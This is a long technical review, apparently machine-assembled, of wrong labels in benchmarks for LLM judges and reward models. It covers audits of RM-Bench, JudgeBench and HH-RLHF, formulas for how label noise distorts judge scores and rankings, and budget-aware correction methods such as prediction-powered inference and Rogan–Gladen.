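These percentages can be higher or lower than the true error rates, because some flags are false alarms and some wrong labels go unflagged. Several subsets are also small. JudgeBench's 14% is 14 items, and only six of them scored above 0.05. Still, the gap between JudgeBench's knowledge questions and RM-Bench's mathematics is large, even though both take their labels from an answer key.

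RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons have the highest share of flagged labels, although Land and Bikel describe the set as human-verified in their summary. The audit flagged 15% of the easy comparisons and 13% of the normal ones, which use the same prompts, so the extra flags must come from pairing a plainer right reply with a more elaborate wrong one. Either shortening made the right reply worse or the strong models prefer elaborate replies, and the answers alone do not show which.

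Reading the items supports the first explanation in at least some cases. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The reply labelled correct restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected reply contains working code. The strongest models also seem fairly resistant to style. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 scored 91.8% on 500 RM-Bench prompts when both replies had the same style and 90.1% when the wrong one was more elaborate. But only about a tenth of RM-Bench's prompts are chat, so the average could hide a larger effect on those prompts.

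The flags are also not independent. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 129 chat prompts in RM-Bench, each with up to three hard comparisons, so the 112 flagged comparisons could come from as few as 38 prompts. In a recipe for opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken curry, the planted error was calling the dish a soup. Every version of the rejected reply contains this error, so one weak error can produce several doubtful items.

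### Where the wrong labels come from

Wrong labels most often come from labelling rules that reward the wrong thing. RewardBench took some of its pairs from MT-Bench and labelled as better the reply that GPT-4 had scored higher. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 gave 7 to 8 out of 10 to a 13-item list that includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. It gave 5 to 6 to a short, accurate reply. GPT-4 apparently rewarded length and missed the error, so RewardBench labels the inaccurate reply as the better one.

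**Errors copied from a source** can pass through several benchmarks. A JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, as the formula in the question confirms. When MMLU-Pro converted the original problem into a multiple-choice question with ten options, the key was wrongly set to 198.7 metres, and JudgeBench copied it. JudgeBench's "right" reply gives 198.7 and its "wrong" one 202.7, so both are wrong and the rejected reply is closer. Similarly, the GSM8K key says that two people who each eat four apples a day eat 150 in 30 days. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options in the multiple-choice version.

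**Items without a single best answer** make up the rest. In one GSM8K question, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The reference answer is $75, but most models answered $105. Such items are more common further down the ranking, which explains much of the fall in precision after the top 200.

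To address these causes, Land and Bikel advise developers to read, before release, the items that models disagree about, recheck labels taken from another dataset, and avoid mechanical rules that equate obeying a constraint with giving a good reply.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

Copied errors can also come from the program that calculates the reference answers. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) looked for such errors in nine benchmarks that test whether models apply written policies. They compared reference answers with the rules and case facts behind them, and ran the released programs. This takes more expertise than collecting models' answers, but it can show which step went wrong.

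In RuleArena Tax, the rules tell the taxpayer to enter zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. In one case, it recorded a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703 under the rules. Correcting that step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

In some benchmarks, the answer to one task becomes an input to a later one. OpenExempt tests whether models can work out how much of a person's property the law protects from creditors. In one part of the benchmark, models receive the results of earlier calculations as solved steps. One such step limits a particular rule's protection of an $8,200 car to $4,450, but the reference answer to the later task protects the whole car under the same rule. Conflicts like this affect 33 of the 100 records in that part. Rerunning the program that generates the answers doesn't reveal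 the conflicts, because it reproduces the same numbers. Xiao and Cai do not settle which figure is legally correct.

They chose the benchmarks and many of the cases deliberately, so their findings do not show how common such errors are.

### A reward model that matches suspect labels

A judge model that works out which reply is better should usually disagree with a wrong label. If it matches many wrong labels, it may have learned the labels themselves or the habits of whoever produced them.

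On the four judge benchmarks, most of the reward models matched suspect labels about as often as the generative models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B, which ranks high on RewardBench 2 and matched 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. This gap did not appear on the mathematics and science tests.

Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is accidental contamination, since the model was trained on 40 million pairs of replies from public preference datasets, and some of these may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. The other is over-optimisation, in which developers choose training data or model versions partly by benchmark score, so the model fits a benchmark's quirks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers' paper, includes all four judge benchmarks in its evaluation. That is normal practice, but it means the developers could see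 how their choices affected these scores. The training data for this version is not public, so nobody outside the company can check for overlap.

In tests by Li and colleagues, a related model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 94.0% on RewardBench, slightly above GPT-6, but only 71.1% on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 scored 93.1%. The gap between the two scores could reflect contamination, but a model trained mainly on preferences might also do well on preferences and badly on hard questions. It scored 70.6% on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong reply was more elaborate, so it had clearly not memorised those labels. The Llama version may behave differently.

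### Cheaper audits

Getting answers from 114 models is expensive unless the answers have already been published. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes benchmark auditing as screening items by models' responses and then checking the items' content. Both steps can be much simpler than in Land and Bikel's audit.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used ten models to screen 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer, and that answer differed from the benchmark's key. GPT-5.4 then searched authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability records and internet standards, to decide whether the models' answer or the key was right.

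| Stage or verdict | Questions |
|---|---|
| Flagged by majority disagreement | 1,140 |
| Checked against sources | 998 |
| Label wrong | 238 |
| Label right, so a false alarm | 653 |
| Label and majority answer both wrong | 16 |
| Uncertain | 91 |

In one confirmed error, the answer key lists 60 bytes as the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Most models gave the correct answer, 52 bytes.

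Two people then checked 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions, including examples of all four verdicts. They confirmed 46, found two mistakes, and could not settle the other two from the cited sources. With only 50 decisions, the true rate of correct decisions could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. But GPT-5.4 had to cite its evidence, so a person could check each decision without being an expert on every question.

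Only 24% of the flagged labels that Berriche and colleagues checked were wrong, far below the precision in Land and Bikel's audit. This is probably partly because their panel was small, included several weak models and gave every model an equal vote. Both audits used GPT-5.4 to check the flags, but Land and Bikel showed it other models' arguments, while Berriche and colleagues had it look up the facts. Looking up the facts makes it easier to reject a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so Land and Bikel's precision might have been lower with a similar check. However, their items are mostly comparisons of replies, and many of those have no authoritative source to consult.

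The 24% covers only questions on which most models contradicted the key, so it does not describe cybersecurity benchmarks in general. AthenaBench alone accounted for 795 of the 1,140 flags. Nobody checked the questions the models did not flag, so the number of wrong labels among them is unknown.

Even two models can usefully screen for wrong labels if they are strong judges and each item supplies the evidence. Li and colleagues examined 240 answers from HaluEval, which labels answers by whether the supplied evidence supports them. One team member, who could not see the labels or the models' verdicts, checked every answer on which GPT-6 or a cheaper judge, JEV, disagreed with the label. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the team member found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. By that one person's judgement, at least 10% of the labels in the sample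 were wrong.

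## How label errors change judge scores and rankings

The effect of wrong labels on a judge's score depends on how many there are and whether the judge tends to make mistakes on the same items.

### Wrong labels at random

Suppose a judge is right on a share a of two-way items, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels have nothing to do with the judge's mistakes. The judge matches the label when both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of items, and when both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e. Together,

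score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With 10% wrong labels, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The score drops by e(2a − 1), where e is the share of wrong labels and a is the judge's true accuracy, so wrong labels lower the scores of good judges more than those of mediocre ones. A judge that is right 70% of the time loses only 4 points, and one that guesses at random loses none.

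The gap between two judges shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

| Wrong labels | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a 95% judge | Score of a 90% judge | Items needed to separate the last two, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 1 |
| 2% | 98% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 1.6 times |
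| 20% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 2.8 times |

The last column assumes that both judges answer the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they differ can separate them. If the 95% judge alone is right on 75 of 1,000 pairs and the 90% judge alone is right on 25, the lead is 50. With 10% wrong labels, the split becomes 70 to 30 on average and the lead falls to 40. The chance variation in the lead is still about 10 pairs, the square root of the 100 on which they differ. To show the lead as clearly as before, the benchmark needs (50/40)², or about 1.6 times as many pairs. For a label error rate e, this multiplier is 1/(1 − 2e)². If each judge answered a separate sample, the benchmark would need about three times as many pairs as it would with correct labels.

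Error rates can exceed 10%. In *SALUS* (2026), reviewers checked 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found 68 (34%) faulty.

With c answer options instead of two, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ce/(c − 1), as Toner and Storkey (2024) show in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. This assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the other options. For a best-of-four item with 10% wrong labels, the factor is 0.87. They also prove that under this kind of noise, the model with the best score is truly the best if there are enough items and the noise is not extreme. They prove no such guarantee for other kinds of noise. In their experiments, the noisy score still worked well for choosing a model, but they were choosing among versions of one image classifier from a single training run. Judges from different companies probably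 differ more in where they make mistakes than those versions do.

A researcher who knows the error rate can turn the two-way formula round:

accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e).

A score of 86% with 10% wrong labels then corrects to an accuracy of 95%. But if the researcher knows only that the error rate is between 5% and 12%, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 97%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction for annotators who wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at different rates. Both corrections require the judge's mistakes to be independent of the annotators' once the true answer is fixed. Without that independence, the correction can give an impossible accuracy, such as 107.5% for a score of 96% with 10% wrong labels.

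### Mistakes that the judge shares with the labels

A judge can score 96% when 10% of the labels are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs are mislabelled. Judge A is right on 92 pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors, so its expected score is about 84%. Judge B is right on only 90 pairs, but it scores 96% because 8 of its 10 mistakes are on mislabelled pairs, where they match the wrong label.

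| Pairs out of 100 | Judge A (on average) | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 92 | 90 |
| Judge and label are both right | 82.8 | 88 |
| Judge and label are both wrong | 0.8 | 8 |
| Score | 83.6 | 96 |

Judge B is the worse judge, yet it leads by more than 12 points. If b is the share of pairs on which the judge and the label are both wrong, then

score = a − e + 2b.

The score therefore overstates a judge's accuracy if the judge matches more than half of the wrong labels, and understates it if the judge matches fewer. The suspect labels in Land and Bikel's audit probably raised the score of the reward model that matched 78% of them and lowered the scores of its competitors, which matched 38%.

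Judge B's pattern is likely when the labels come from a model that resembles the judge, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions in place of the answer key. Models less accurate than the labelling model scored above their true accuracy, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the labelling model had given the same one. The boost was often larger for models from the same company as the labelling model. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for right answers to questions that the labelling model had got wrong. The labelling model would score 100% on such a test, so no more accurate model could rank above it.

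Choosing a labelling model from another company may not help much if all judges share the same bias. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of AI agents that operate computers. In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge. If a model with the same bias had supplied the labels, most of those errors would have counted as correct verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges from different vendors agreed with one another more than with the human labels, even when one was an ordinary LLM and the other a model built only to make decisions. Some of the disagreement with the human labels may come from unstated conventions among the raters rather than mistakes by the judges, but the data could not separate the two.

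Researchers sometimes test a ranking by flipping labels at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to compare the safety of other models, did this 1,000 times at realistic and higher error rates. The rankings hardly changed, and their average correlations with the original were 0.93 to 0.98. But random flips shrink all the gaps between models' scores by the same factor, so they will rarely reorder models whose scores are clearly different. The paper acknowledges that the test does not rule out systematic bias, which is what puts judge B ahead of judge A.

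### An audit of human preference labels

Most of these examples are hypothetical or concern labels made by models. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how repairing human labels changes a reward model's score in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They audited the 8,552 pairs in the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies.

They first had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, predict the human choice for each pair, with and without seeing a similar pair and its label. They repeated this with 15 similar pairs and flagged the 450 test pairs on which the examples had the most unusual effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was objectively wrong. In one flagged pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The reply labeled as better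 suggests trying to drive as a test, while the other recommends a bus or an Uber.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the similar pairs. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the check. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness, since Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. But if the models differed only in strictness, Gemini and Claude would have agreed on about 87% of comparisons, and no two models agreed on more than 68%. The average kappa comes to only about 0.2. The models must often have disagreed about which labels were wrong, so it is safer to treat the 191 as possible errors than as established ones.

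The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B as a reward model on the original training data and scored it on three versions of the test split.

| Test split | Pairs scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 8,535 | 68.45% |
| Cleaned (all 191 suspected errors removed) | 8,344 | 69.19% |
| Repaired (142 labels reversed, 49 pairs removed) | 8,486 | 69.18% |

Accuracy rose by about 0.7 points either way. The formula for random errors predicts a gain of 0.9 points at this error rate of 2.2%, so this model does not seem to have benefited much from the wrong labels. The gain is small partly because the model is not very accurate; a judge that is right 95% of the time would have gained 2 points.

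The split may contain many more wrong labels. Gemini also judged the label wrong on 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. At the 18.4% rate, the split would contain nearly 1,600 wrong labels, most of them still present in the cleaned version. If these errors were random, the reward model's true accuracy would be about 79%, not 69%. These estimates are speculative because they rely on one model's judgments, and asking Gemini to compare contradictory pairs may have made it more likely to judge labels wrong.

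Repairing the test labels did not change any rankings. Song and colleagues compared four reward models, three of them trained on cleaned or repaired data, and the order was the same on all three test splits. But the first and last models were only 0.5 to 0.6 points apart, and two training runs on the top model's data differed by 0.4 points on the original split, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better.

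### When a steady score hides changed verdicts

A score can stay almost the same even though many individual verdicts change. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* rescored the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best classifier's accuracy rose by only a point. It gained about 9 points because 26% of its original errors became correct, and lost about 8 because 13% of its original successes became errors. Like judge B, the classifier had been getting credit for matching wrong labels, which in these cases named something that was not in the picture.

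Rankings can also be more stable than scores. On a sample of 598 images from the whole of ImageNet-Hard, the study accepted either the original label or the class that two model judges named. This raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but only about one in 20 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.90). The wrong labels had evidently lowered most models' scores by a similar amount.

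### How close the top judges are

The best judges now score about 93% to 95% on JudgeBench. On the full set of 350 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about six pairs higher in Subramanian's tests than GPT-6 did in tests by Li and colleagues. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges, most of them open-weight, on smaller samples from several benchmarks. Kimi-K3 came first on both JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

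| Benchmark sample | Pairs | Kimi-K3 | Next best | Lead in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 154 | 93.5% | 90.9% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 414 | 94.4% | 94.0% (Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B) | 2 |

These figures are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmarks, because Cao and colleagues screened the pairs using Qwen3.5-27B's verdicts. They also converted RewardBench 2's best-of-four items into pairs, which are easier to guess correctly.

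Both leads are too small to rank the judges. Even if the judges differed on only four JudgeBench pairs, and Kimi-K3 was right on all four, two equally good judges would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. For the two-pair lead on RewardBench 2, the chance is at least one in two. As a rough rule, a lead should be at least twice the square root of the number of items on which the two judges differ, so judges that differ on 36 items would need a lead of at least 12.

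Other leaderboards have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) puts 13 models in the leading tier, and the top two could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on checking whether sources supported a claim and found none statistically distinguishable from the rest.

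*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of how indistinguishable a benchmark's top five models have become. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between first and fifth place divided by its standard error. Values near 1 mean that the benchmark no longer separates the leaders. On Cao and colleagues' samples, the index is about 0.08 for JudgeBench and 0.74 for RewardBench 2. The usual version deliberately inflates the standard error by using the square root of the number of items, which raises the values to 0.82 and 0.99. With the ordinary standard error, JudgeBench can still separate first place from fifth, but not first from second.

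None of these calculations allows for wrong labels. When two judges differ on a pair, correcting a wrong label moves a point from one to the other, so the lead changes by two points. Two corrections could erase Kimi-K3's lead on JudgeBench, and one could erase its lead on RewardBench 2. Land and Bikel flagged 14 of the 97 JudgeBench knowledge pairs they fitted, so two wrong labels among 154 pairs would not be surprising.

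In the worst case, one judge matches every wrong label and the other matches none, which distorts the gap between them by twice the label error rate. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the distortion is 4 percentage points, more than the leader's margin on either sample. Adding items with the same kinds of label errors would reduce chance variation but not this distortion.

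## How to spend a limited budget for human labels

A developer who can pay people to check only part of a benchmark can use the checks to repair wrong labels or to estimate how many labels are wrong. To repair labels, people should check the items most likely to be mislabelled. To estimate how many are wrong, the developer needs random samples that include labels everyone expects to be right, since errors there would otherwise go unnoticed.

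### The same budget spent three ways

Suppose three models label 10,000 items and experts check them at C-SafeQA's audit rates: 20% of the items on which all three models agree, 40% of those on which only two agree, and 80% of those on which all three differ. The tier sizes and error rates in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Agreement tier | Items | Wrong provisional labels | Items experts read | Errors they fix |
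|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 8,000 | 2% (160) | 1,600 | 32 |
| Two against one | 1,700 | 15% (255) | 680 | 102 |
| All three differ | 300 | 40% (120) | 240 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.35% (535) | 2,520 | 230 |

The experts read 2,520 items, or 25.2% of the total. If they are always right, the share of wrong labels falls from 5.35% to 3.05%. The next table compares this with two other ways of choosing 2,520 items. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

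| Audit | Wrong labels left | Margin for the error rate among unanimous labels | Margin for the wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of every tier | 4.0% | ±0.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| C-SafeQA's rates | 3.05% | ±0.6 points | ±0.6 points |
| Every disagreement and 6.5% of unanimous items | 1.5% | ±1.2 points | ±0.9 points |

Reading every disagreement leaves half as many errors as C-SafeQA's rates do, because experts find errors much faster among disagreements. On average, they find one wrong label in about every seven items that split two to one, compared with one in every 50 unanimous items. However, all the remaining errors are then in the unanimous tier, which the developer has measured least precisely. The experts would find about 10 errors in 520 unanimous items, so their estimate of the 2% error rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

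C-SafeQA's checking rates are close to ideal for measuring the overall error rate, at least with these invented numbers. The most precise estimate comes from dividing the checks in proportion to each tier's size times √(e(1 − e)), where e is the tier's error rate. That would put 60%, 32% and 8% of the checks in the three tiers, compared with 63%, 27% and 10% under C-SafeQA's rates.

Experts also make mistakes, which matters most where the models are nearly always right. If experts mislabel 3% of items, independently of the models, replacing 1,600 unanimous labels with theirs would raise the expected number of errors from 32 to 48. A developer can avoid this by asking a second expert before overruling a unanimous vote.

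### How many items to check

To estimate an error rate e to within a margin w, a developer needs a random sample of about

n = 3.84 × e(1 − e) / w²

items from a large benchmark. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, a margin of two percentage points takes about 460 items and a margin of one point takes about 1,800. For a benchmark as small as JudgeBench, with 350 pairs, the two-point margin takes about 200, and reading all 350 may be simpler.

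As a rule of thumb, if people check n items and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. It therefore takes 300 items without an error to show that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

### What a human label costs

The price of human labels varies more than a hundredfold, depending on the task and the annotators. Freelancers in *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) earned $5 for 40 choices between two analyses of a short text. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two law graduates $15 an hour to check whether 800 requests for legal advice were complete. Validators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level search questions, earned about $7 an hour. *PlaylistEval* (2026) had three people compare each of 152 pairs of answers about very long videos and paid them $8.23 an hour. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 scores and comparisons from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $125 to $1,000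 an hour. Most of the figures below are reported totals divided by the number of judgments.

| Judgment | Time each | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two analyses of a short text | up to 45 seconds | 12.5 cents |
| Checking whether a legal request is complete | about 1 minute | 28 cents |
| Validating an expert-level search question | 4 minutes | 47 cents |
| Comparing two answers about long videos | 11 minutes | $1.57 |
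| Scoring or comparing legal answers | 5 minutes | $16 |

Model labels cost far less than human labels. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded a report for 27 cents on average. Each report has about 300 criteria, so one verdict cost around a tenth of a cent, less than a hundredth of the price of the cheapest human label in the table.

At these prices, having three experts read each of the 2,520 items in the invented audit would cost about $2,000 at the law graduates' rate and $120,000 at the lawyers'. The developer could reduce this cost by having one expert read each unanimous item and adding the other two only if that expert disagrees with the models. If the first expert is wrong 3% of the time, the unanimous tier would take about 1,760 readings instead of 4,800. This approach misses an error only when the first expert makes the same mistake as the models.

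Checking is also quicker than labelling from scratch. MRMR's annotators took ten minutes per question and its validators took four, although checkers may anchor on the existing label. Asking raters to explain their choices takes more time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a preference took less than a minute without reasons and about six minutes with them. A developer on a tight budget could ask for reasons only when labels conflict.

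PlaylistEval used raters to check 152 pairs on a small budget of about $716. The majority of raters agreed with the benchmark's label on 147 of them. If the raters were right about the other five, about 3% of the labels in the sample are wrong, but the rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 1% to 7.5%.

### Correcting a judge's score from a sample

Human checks of a random sample can also correct a judge's score on the whole benchmark. The method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). The researcher first calculates how often the judge matches the provisional labels on all items. On the audited sample, the researcher scores the judge twice, once against the human labels and once against the provisional ones, and adds the difference to the overall score:

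corrected score = provisional score on all items + (human score − provisional score on the sample).

Suppose a judge matches 88% of all the provisional labels. On the audited sample, it matches 85% of the human labels and 89% of the provisional ones. The provisional labels overstated its score by four points there, so PPI gives a corrected score of 88 + (85 − 89) = 84%. The judge matched the provisional labels one point more often on this sample than overall, so the sample was probably slightly easy for it. PPI adjusts for this, which is why the corrected score is one point below the 85% the researcher would report from the human labels alone.

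PPI is also more precise than the sample alone if the provisional labels are good. Suppose the sample has 400 items, and scoring against the provisional labels wrongly marks the judge correct on 5% of them and incorrect on 1%. The corrected score then has a margin of ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.5 for the 85% from the sample alone. Reaching ±2.4 with only human labels would take about 870 items.

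Each judge needs its own correction. Subtracting four points from every judge's score would leave the ranking unchanged, and judges that share the labelling models' mistakes would keep any advantage they had. Separate corrections need no extra human labels, because the same human label on an item can be used to rescore every judge.

PPI assumes that the human labels are right. If annotators saw the provisional labels first and tended to accept them, the correction will be too small.

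### When some tiers have more checks than others

PPI in this simple form needs a sample in which every item had the same chance of selection. In the first audit, experts checked the disputed tiers more often, so 230 of the 2,520 labels they read, or 9.1%, were wrong. The true rate was 5.35%. To correct for this, each checked item has to count for all the items it represents. At a 20% audit rate it counts five times, at 40% two and a half times, and at 80% 1.25 times:

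32 × 5 + 102 × 2.5 + 96 × 1.25 = 535,

which is the correct number of errors in the 10,000 items. The same weights apply to the difference between the human and provisional scores when a researcher corrects a judge's score.

People who use a benchmark can correct a new judge's score this way only if the benchmark's developers publish which items people checked, each item's tier or audit rate, and both the provisional and final labels. The records must include the labels that experts confirmed as well as those they changed, because both are part of the sample. Without such records, outsiders cannot use C-SafeQA's audit to correct a judge's score.

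PPI may add little once the sample is already spread sensibly across groups. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on datasets with complete human labels, revealing only some of the labels to each method. They sorted items into ten groups by an LLM judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the human labels. On three preference datasets, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the groups in place, even the best possible PPI-style linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

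Developers of judge benchmarks can expect somewhat more from PPI because they have to use the same audited sample for every judge. They can group items by agreement tier, but they cannot also group them in advance by how well a future judge will do on them.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving more human labels to groups in which the automatic scores suggested more uncertainty. Among 19 question-answering systems, this halved the squared error for one and raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the rule cut the highest-scoring group's share from 25 labels to 5 because its scores were close to 1, but people found only 77% of the group's answers supported by the cited evidence. A developer who checks few unanimous labels because the models seem certain takes the same risk.

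Using early results to decide where to check next can also make interval estimates less reliable. When Liu and colleagues pooled the early labels with the later ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and adding complexity only if it proves useful.

Some tools automate these choices. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that can set checking rates from the prices of model and expert labels. *Metric Match* (2026) uses other models' scores in place of human scores to choose which texts people should label.

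### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a judge benchmark, it uses two rates from the audited sample. Let q₁ be the share of the judge's right verdicts that the provisional labels count as right, and q₀ the share of its wrong verdicts that they count as wrong. Then

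accuracy = (provisional score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If both rates equal 1 − e, this becomes the earlier correction for random label errors.

In the PPI example, the judge is right on 85% of the sample, and the provisional labels credit it on 84 of those 85 points, so q₁ is 98.8%. It is wrong on the other 15%, of which the provisional labels catch 10 points, so q₀ is 66.7%. The corrected score is

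(0.88 + 0.667 − 1) / (0.667 + 0.988 − 1) = 83.5%,

close to PPI's 84%. But with 400 audited items, the margin is about ±3.3 points, hardly better than the ±3.5 from human labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large random samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and equally precise only if the automatic labels are perfect. The paper also tests both methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using LLM judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. With human labels for 10% of the votes, 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for a version of PPI that adjusts how much weight the automatic labels get.

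Using the LLM judges does not seem to have narrowed even the best of these intervals. Ten percent of the votes is only 40 to 50 human labels per pair of models, and by the usual formula a simple average of those labels would have a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were often not much better than chance at predicting the votes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue for Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It has an advantage when the human-checked items are not a random sample of the benchmark, for instance because they come from an older, easier set. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. On a test where half the answers are correct, it accepts 60% of all answers. If 75% of the answers in the human-checked set are correct, the judge also accepts 75% of that set, because its two kinds of mistake cancel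 out. PPI would therefore make no correction, and its estimate for the test would be 60%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be the correct 50%, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only if the automatic labels are accurate enough. By a formula that Lee and colleagues derive, labels that are equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even labels that are 95% accurate help only when the system under test is right between 6% and 94% of the time. The best LLM judges score 93% to 95% on JudgeBench, so Rogan–Gladen would be of little use for scoring them there.

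In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That number does not apply generally, because the example's figures imply that the system is almost never right. If half the system's answers were correct, the same formula would require about 640 labels.

It is also risky to apply error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. On the measure q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Comparing the models with one set of error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. The same could happen on a judge benchmark if the labelling models catch one judge's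 mistakes more often than another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the error rates differ between parts of the data.

PPI is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen for a judge benchmark when humans have labeled a random sample of its items. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the only human labels come from outside the benchmark.

### Why model labels rarely save more than half

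Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. It applies when people check a random sample, both the human and the automatic scores are yes or no, and the correction is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic scores, the correction can make each human label worth at most

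1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many model labels are available. If the automatic scores are right no more often than the model under test, and at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Each human label is then worth at most two.

On a judge benchmark, the model under test is the LLM judge, and the automatic scores come from the provisional labels. With two-way items, such a score is right exactly when the provisional label is right. So if the provisional labels and the judge are each right 95% of the time, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the PPI example, 94% of the provisional labels were right but the judge was right only about 84% of the time, which is why PPI could make 400 human labels worth 870.

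The limit rises as the provisional labels become more accurate. If they have half as many errors as the judge, the limit is four instead of two. Developers therefore gain most when the model that provides the labels is clearly more accurate than the judge they want to test, but such a model is hard to find when the judge is among the best available.

Reaching the ceiling also requires the right form of PPI. When the labels and the judge are both 95% accurate and their errors are independent, the simple version is no more precise than human labels alone. A version that gives the provisional scores about half their usual weight is as precise as using about 1.8 times as many human labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate that weight from the audit, which contains few errors if it is small and the judge is very accurate.

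On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Dorner and colleagues found gains above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, gains were always below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and slightly above two for Llama 3 70B.

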